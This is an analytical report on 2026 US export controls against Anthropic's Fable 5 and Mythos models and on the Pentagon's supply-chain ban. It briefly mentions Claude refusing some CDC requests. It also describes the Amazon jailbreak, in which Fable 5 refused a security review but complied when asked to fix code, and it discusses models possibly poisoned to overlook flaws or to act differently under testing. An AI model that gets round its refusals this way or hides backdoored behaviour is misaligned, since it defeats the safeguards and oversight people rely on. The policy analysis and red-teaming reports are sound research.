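The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have claimed an exemption for software that is already widely disseminated. This would have been difficult to argue, because Anthropic had let the public use its software without distributing copies. But if giving access does not count as dissemination, it is hard to see why it should count as an export.

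Commerce's best reply is that a model can be distilled, meaning that someone can send it an enormous number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, using it is no longer clearly different from receiving it.

The Harvard essay replies by comparing models to ordinary software. Computers run object code, which people generally cannot read, unlike the source code that programmers write. A specialist can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of effort, yet BIS excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. The essay concludes that access to a model likewise should not count as a release just because the model could be distilled.

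That comparison works for foreigners inside the United States but not for the lawyer in Toronto, because a company that sends object code abroad has exported software. The better objection in her case is that Anthropic sent her nothing except the lease. Distillation is a serious reason to limit customers who send millions of questions, or to refuse certain laboratories, but a poor reason to cut off someone who sends ten.

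In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's case based on the purpose of the law. On this reading, export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and they exist to govern civilian products with military uses, such as frontier models. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, says the controls are difficult to apply to hosted models because people abroad can use a model's capabilities without possessing the technology.

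Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. He also finds it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export, and his case for the government rests mainly on dangerous outputs. Under the current definitions, Commerce probably could restrict the weights and might be able to restrict some outputs, but its claim to control every foreigner's use of the model goes well beyond either.

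### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 act to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items under its control. The bill's supporters were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent time on advanced American chips they are not allowed to buy. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

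Rozenshtein infers that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software online. Mayer Brown draws the same conclusion and adds that Lutnick's letter appears to rely on a power that the bill was meant to create.

The inference is reasonable, but it would not decide a court case. A vote in one chamber does not change the law, and legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubts about a power an agency already has. BIS's three opinions are better evidence, because BIS now claims the power but told companies in those opinions that remote access fell outside its rules.

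If the bill became law, BIS could treat remote access much as it treats an export, but only when the item being accessed was under its control. For an order like Lutnick's, BIS would still have to show that the model was such an item and explain why concern about a few countries' intelligence services justified requiring a licence for everyone else.

### The lawsuit and the power's later use

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company had been building Fable 5 into its product and employed developers in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion had asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement.

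Legion argued that no export classification covered access to a model hosted in the cloud, and that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger such as Legion therefore has to show that the department exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution, and not just that its order was poorly reasoned.

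The court never ruled on the merits. Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that any company building on American AI still faced the threat of arbitrary disruption. She represented a company whose business had been disrupted, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence, which supports her claim. A short-lived order is difficult to test in court because the government can withdraw it before a judge rules on the merits.

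Anthropic is the only AI developer publicly known to have received such a letter about its models. This is weak evidence that no other developer has received one, since the letters are confidential and this one became public because Anthropic announced it.

Officials have already used the power as a threat. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the president's order of 2 June. That order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models. A developer may therefore refuse to take part, but it then risks receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. It would have to comply immediately, while the courts decided whether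 Commerce had the authority to send the letter.

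## Whether stopping a model protects or weakens defenders

Whether or not the June export order was lawful, many security specialists opposed it because they thought it would make American networks easier to attack. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the programmer who has to fix it, so withdrawing the model takes a tool away from both. The order made people safer only if attackers lost more than defenders did.

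### The practitioners' case

On 14 June, two days after the order, Alex Stamos published an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the controls. Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, now works for Corridor, an AI security start-up. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current and former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* put the total at nearly 150.

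The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They said OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could review code in much the same way.

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos argued that the decisive change came in 2025, when models became better and far cheaper than human experts at finding flaws. Since then, he said, people with modest skills have been able to find several flaws in an obscure piece of open-source software and write working exploits for them. If so, attackers already have the tools they need, and defenders can keep up only by using the best models themselves.

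Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, supported this with a precedent. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report flaws or help the victims of an attack. Moussouris spent years on the American team that negotiated exemptions for them. She also cited the US export controls on strong encryption that led companies to ship browsers with weak encryption in the 1990s. The Wassenaar case is the better comparison, because encryption mainly protects people, while Mythos also writes exploits.

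The letter has weaknesses. Most signatories had not read the Amazon paper that set off the order, and many work for companies that buy or sell AI security tools. They know what defenders use these models for, but they had no special knowledge of what Amazon's researchers unlocked. Zack Korman, co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, said the letter's statements contradict each other. They are certainly in tension, because defenders lose little when one model disappears if others are nearly as good. Stamos's position is more moderate than the letter's slogan. He told Hendrix that Mythos is almost certainly the best model for finding flaws and is especially strong at writing exploits.

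### What the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do

Anthropic gave Moussouris the Amazon paper to review, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she said Anthropic was not paying her. Her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and thinks nobody can block it without making the model worse at defence.

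Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Such code can be much the same as a test script, because the surest way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to search for flaws.

Anthropic then tried the paper's examples on other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the one exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result. Stamos, who had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, also said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models.

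Officials described something much more serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access all of Mythos's cyber abilities through Fable 5, but Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon had reached only "portions" of them. An unnamed official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level. The official said any model at that level should go through the administration first so that the government could make sure its own defences were ready.

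The government has published nothing to support the claim about Mythos's full abilities, and both Moussouris and Stamos contradict it. Stamos said Amazon did not claim to have made Fable 5 search a huge program for hours and then write a complete exploit chain, the ability that sets Mythos apart.

The officials' worry is harder to dismiss if it is limited to subtle flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and the paper tested it on known or planted flaws that Anthropic called minor and relatively simple. Weaker models could find those flaws too, but that is little evidence of how Fable 5 would respond to the same request if the code contained a subtle one. Neither side has published a test of this.

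CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards is the best evidence against the officials' position. But Anthropic is the only public source for that verdict, and it did not say what CAISI's researchers had tried.

The jailbreak may also have prompted the order without being its main cause. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. It also cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he referred to "diversion risks" (Fox Business), which would remain even if the argument about the jailbreak were settled.

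### What the new filter gained and cost

Anthropic says its new classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, an older model that can find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's own tests. If the company is right that the jailbreak was minor, an attacker whose request is blocked still gets much the same answer. The classifier improves security only if the officials were right that the technique could get more out of Fable 5.

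The burden falls mostly on legitimate users. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many more false alarms the new classifier raises. Even a low false-alarm rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because attackers send so few of the requests. In a hypothetical case where 100 out of a million requests come from attackers, a filter that catches 99 per cent of them stops 99. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, it blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for every attacker's request it stops.

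After the relaunch, Moussouris complained about this in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, because routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. She expected other American developers to adopt oversensitive filters too, for fear of an order like the one Anthropic received.

Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help with flaws that other widely available models could find, and to block searches for flaws that they could not. A classifier cannot cleanly separate the two, because it has to decide when the request arrives, before anyone knows what flaws the code contains or how hard they will be to find.

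### How severe the jailbreak was

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level is based on its total score across four criteria.

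| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Disputed: none according to Anthropic's tests, a great deal according to officials |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target and task it works on | Fairly broad, since the request suits almost any code |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Mixed: a simple request, followed by several manual steps |
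| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Very high: a programmer might type it by accident |

The entries in the last column are unofficial and apply Anthropic's published definitions to public accounts of the case. Capability gain, in the first row, decides the outcome because a jailbreak that scores zero on it gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. On Anthropic's evidence, the case that led to every customer losing access to its best models was a level 0. If the officials were right, high scores on all four criteria could have put it near the top of the scale.

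The draft lets assessors raise a rating, for instance when a jailbreak relies on a fundamental ability that would take a long time to fix. Moussouris's argument that nobody can remove this behaviour would count towards a higher rating, though she meant it as a reason to leave the model alone.

The scale has a deeper problem for governments, because capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds the flaw in Log4j. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to judge what one jailbreak adds. But if three developers sold equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one would score zero because of the other two, even though a national security official has to worry about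 all three together.

### Whether attackers have substitutes

Restricting a model gives defenders time only if attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, objected that the Amazon technique also worked on GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. The government could have fixed that inconsistency by restricting GPT-5.5 as well, but it cannot restrict an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

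The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, while the ban was in force. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short hacking tasks. On simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, which was about seven months old. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Claude model.

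Attackers could already get the abilities that Amazon demonstrated. Opus 4.6 was one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration, and GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on short tasks. Kimi K2.7 had itself passed Anthropic's test.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found, however, that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was well behind the best American models in the abilities that make Mythos special. On 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that ran the attacker's own code, while the leading models did so for 20 on average. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

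However, Kimi K3 completed that attack in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found it much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, and suggested that the gap on some long tasks may be shrinking.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later measurement by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. It uses a different set of tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened since July. David Sacks, who defended the export order, said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China in AI generally, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

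GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, one will match it around March or April 2027. This estimate is rough at best. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April, and in December it reported another rapid advance in closed models.

Chinese developers may also choose to limit their models' hacking ability. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it planned to publish as an open-weight model by 4 November. This cut the score on the company's own test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The reduction was modest, and the new model still beat its predecessor. Anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in, and the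 NCSC said Russian hackers were already retraining open-weight models.

All this supports keeping Mythos itself from the general public, since that probably denied attackers some important abilities for about half a year. It does not support withdrawing Fable 5 over what Amazon demonstrated, because attackers could get the same help from a free download.

### Whether defenders can use the time

Half a year is useful only if defenders can work during it. The June order at first took Mythos 5 away from everyone, including the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the NSA was also affected. The order therefore stopped the repair work that a restriction is supposed to allow for two weeks, until Lutnick let the first institutions back in. Anthropic's own limits on Mythos since April were better designed,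 because they kept the model from the public while letting selected defenders use it.

Most organisations are not among those selected. Even CISA had no access to Mythos Preview in April. Moussouris expects most organisations will never qualify, and will have to use Fable 5 and put up with its false alarms.

Access alone would not help many defenders much. Stamos said that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, had spent about a million dollars running Mythos on its own code. A rural hospital could not afford that, and it does not write most of the software it depends on. It needs the makers of that software to find the flaws and its own staff to install the fixes. Losing access to a model therefore does the most harm to the people who maintain widely used software, including volunteers. The hospital suffers later, when fixes arrive late or not at all.

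OODA Loop's *We have a limited window* reports that in August, 116 companies and other bodies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, called for a coordinated government effort to fund cyber defence and improve access for hospitals and water treatment plants. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) quotes their prediction that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. Many signatories sell the products that this money would buy, but their point about poorly funded services is sound.

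Fixes can also help attackers. Open-source projects often publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users, and the changed lines show where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker may therefore not need a Mythos-class model to find a difficult flaw, because a defender who uses one will reveal the flaw by publishing the fix. In such cases, restricting Mythos-class models gives little protection unless updates reach users quickly.

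### What would show that a restriction worked

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after three days on sale, so few attackers can have come to rely on it. A fortnight with few attacks in June would therefore not have shown whether the withdrawal protected defenders.

To justify a restriction before imposing it, the government would need to show that the model gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. An independent tester could take software with serious unpublished flaws and compare what people find using the jailbroken model, the best open-weight model, and ordinary tools. Few tests measure this directly. Help Net Security notes that AISI's December test, for example, did not measure how much the OpenAI models could help a human attacker.

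While a restriction is in force, the most useful evidence would be what attackers do after losing access. Developers can see which accounts they have banned, and investigators can sometimes tell from captured tools which model an attacker used. If the same groups switched to GLM or Kimi and carried on at the same pace, the restriction achieved little. If they gave up on difficult targets, or took much longer to break in, it probably helped.

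The best test of whether defenders used their time will be possible when an open-weight model matches Mythos. Researchers could run that model on the software that Glasswing partners have been searching since April, and on similar software outside the programme. The head start was worth having if most of the serious flaws the model finds in the partners' software have already been fixed on the machines people use, and the other software is in worse condition. If the same flaws are still open in both, keeping Mythos from the public only postponed the danger. Stamos predicted in June that Chinese open-weight models would be far ahead of Mythos within a year, so researchers should be able to run this test by the summer of 2027.

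## Excluding a developer from defence supply

In March 2026, three months before the export order, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and told its staff and contractors to stop using Claude for defence work. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about hacking. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept a supplier's limits on lawful operations.

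The Pentagon relied on two statutes to ban Anthropic from defence work, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It won one case and lost the other, so the ban still applied at last report.

### What the two statutes allow

Congress passed the first statute, now 10 USC 3252, in 2010 because it feared that hostile suppliers could plant malicious code or faulty parts in military systems. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Congress was concerned that "an adversary" might sabotage a system used for intelligence, military command or weapons, or secretly add a function to it.

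The second statute, 41 USC 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that this statute's definition of a supply-chain risk covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The difference in wording between the two statutes largely explains why the two cases ended differently.

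| | 10 USC 3252 | 41 USC 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defence secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology more broadly, and the data on it |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | An explanation to committees of Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency can postpone if the need is urgent |
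| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

A supplier excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

Neither statute makes a product illegal. In an order of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit (2026) noted that contractors could not use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work but could still use Claude in work for other customers. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove anything until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

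### From contract talks to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's records show no concern about Anthropic as a supplier before March 2026.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for the military already permitted offensive cyber operations, and it agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

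On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that a cloud company with an army contract could not rent computers to Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such an order.

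Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, citing both statutes, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic filed both its suits on 9 March.

### The Pentagon's case

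Commanders need to know that a tool they plan around will work when the operation starts. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called Claude a "black box" that could contain hidden biases, and argued that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits. The Pentagon was badly exposed to such a move because it had relied on a single AI supplier. Michael promised in May that this would "never again" happen, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

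The government cited several incidents. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. An Anthropic executive had also asked a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. In December 2025, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

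The first two incidents are weak evidence. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the operation. The phone call is more troubling, because an officer who has to ask a company for permission during a crisis depends on that company's judgement. But Michael was describing an exception Anthropic had offered to an existing limit, and the Pentagon could have avoided the problem by using another supplier for those tasks.

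Government lawyers also argued in July that AI models are too large and opaque to evaluate like physical equipment, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. This is a serious argument because tests only show how a model responds to the prompts testers tried, and a developer could train it to behave differently in other situations. But it applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect.

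Some critics of the designation accepted part of the Pentagon's argument. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, agreed that Claude raised concerns about a supplier's reliability, but found serious legal problems with what Trump and Hegseth had done. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, went further, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

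### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. Once it hands over a finished model, it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. A new version reaches military users only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested and approved it. The two limits existed only in the contract, not in software. The government did not dispute this evidence. By the summer it had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and instead argued that the company might secretly "poison" a future version.

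Anthropic said the real motive was to punish it for disagreeing in public. Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" when he announced the ban. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here", which an official would be unlikely to write to a company he believed might sabotage the military's weapons.

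OpenAI's contracts also seem to support Anthropic, though their limits may differ from Anthropic's. The contracts bar the use of OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon accepted the same limits from a rival, it is hard to see why they made Anthropic a security risk. However, Michael objected to terms that went beyond the law, and a clause that only repeated existing law would not restrict the Pentagon any further. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which suggests that he thought them weaker than his own.

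### The California rulings

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252. Semafor reported that she found the designation "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious". In law, a decision is arbitrary and capricious if it lacks a reasoned basis. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

Lin made a final ruling on 27 August. She found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and that the government had not shown it would have acted the same way without that criticism. She therefore ruled that the actions were retaliation, which the First Amendment forbids. She also ruled that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by imposing the ban without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond. She thought this mattered in practice, because Anthropic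 could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about the company's access to Claude.

The designation also failed under section 3252 itself. In Lin's reading, Congress was concerned with covert sabotage, and a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available but gave no sign of having considered any. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

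Anthropic won only in part. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

Lin was less convincing about subcontractors. The government argued that if it only stopped buying from Anthropic, Claude could still enter its systems through other companies' products. She answered that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But the rule she cited exempts commercially available off-the-shelf products, and a contractor might argue that the standard version of Claude qualifies. The Pentagon may therefore have had a real reason to do more than stop buying from Anthropic, although Michael did not mention it in his memo.

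### The Washington rulings

In its first decision, on 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while the case continued. The judges did not decide whether the designation was lawful. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought the harm was mainly financial. They found that the burden of forcing the military to keep an unwanted AI supplier during the war with Iran outweighed this harm. They also asked both sides to explain how Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery.

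On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the government did not have to show hostile intent, because section 4713 covers "any person". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough that Anthropic could influence Claude's behaviour, since it trained the model and could supply updates.

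The majority relied on the CDC's trouble with Claude and on Anthropic's questions about the military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority agreed that the Pentagon had skipped required steps before imposing the ban, but considered this a harmless error.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought section 4713 also requires malicious intent. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, said in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the range of conduct that can count as a risk and left contractors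 less certain of where they stood.

The two courts' views on intent are compatible. Steptoe notes that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin attributed its action to Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit attributed it to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

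The timing doesn't show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal of the term or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports the D.C. Circuit's view, since he made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the term. Michael's complaint about the press supports Lin's view. The refusal probably started the process, and anger at the publicity helps explain why Trump and Hegseth went much further than cancelling a contract.

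### Why the ban survived Anthropic's victory

On 3 September, a week after Lin's final ruling, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right about the law, because Lin had ruled on section 3252 and the separate designation under section 4713 had been in force since March. In early June, the Pentagon refused Anthropic's request to reconsider, MLex reported.

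Lin promised a separate order on remedies and refused the government's request to delay it for seven days. She then made her block permanent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported in October that nothing further had happened in that case. The government had appealed against her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

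The president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's boycott remain blocked, but the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. This exclusion is in some ways close to what the Pentagon could have done by choosing another supplier, but it also covers contractors' use of Claude on defence work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former defence secretary Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk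 Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Michael said on television the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

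### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, used Mythos Preview while the department was banning the model's developer. One source told Axios in April that others in the department were also using the model. Later accounts of the test on classified systems suggest that the NSA used the model to search for flaws.

The phase-out period does not explain why the NSA was adopting Mythos Preview, a new product from a supplier it was supposed to stop using. The Pentagon had given its staff months to replace the Claude models they already relied on, but Anthropic did not announce Mythos Preview until five weeks after the designation.

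Michael's explanation to CNBC in May was that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair vulnerabilities, and that the whole government was dealing with it, not just the Pentagon. In November he said that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks that Anthropic refused to support. That statement did not rule out using Claude to search networks for flaws.

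Whether the two positions are consistent depends on which risk the Pentagon feared. If it feared that Anthropic would refuse a task, using Mythos to look for flaws was reasonable, because Anthropic did not object to this work and was offering to help. Losing the tool would also be less dangerous there than during a military operation, where people could die, since an agency looking for flaws could go back to its older methods.

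The NSA's decision makes little sense if the Pentagon feared sabotage. A model that searches secret networks for weaknesses would be ideal for sabotage, because a saboteur could train it to overlook a flaw that an enemy wanted to use. Lin noted that the government gave no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Yet by then, sabotage through a poisoned model was the government's main argument in her court.

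The NSA may have disagreed with its parent department about Anthropic, in which case both could have been honest about their reasons. Axios reported that some officials wanted the dispute to end so that they could use Anthropic's tools, while others still thought the company unreliable. But the NSA's decision to use the model is good evidence that people who knew it well did not expect Anthropic to sabotage it.

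### What exclusion can do about hacking

A supply-chain designation governs what the government and its contractors buy, so it cannot stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. While the designation was in force, Anthropic launched Mythos Preview and later put Fable 5 on public sale, without needing the Pentagon's permission for either. The designation also does not affect foreign customers or criminals, or allow the Pentagon to demand better safeguards on a public product.

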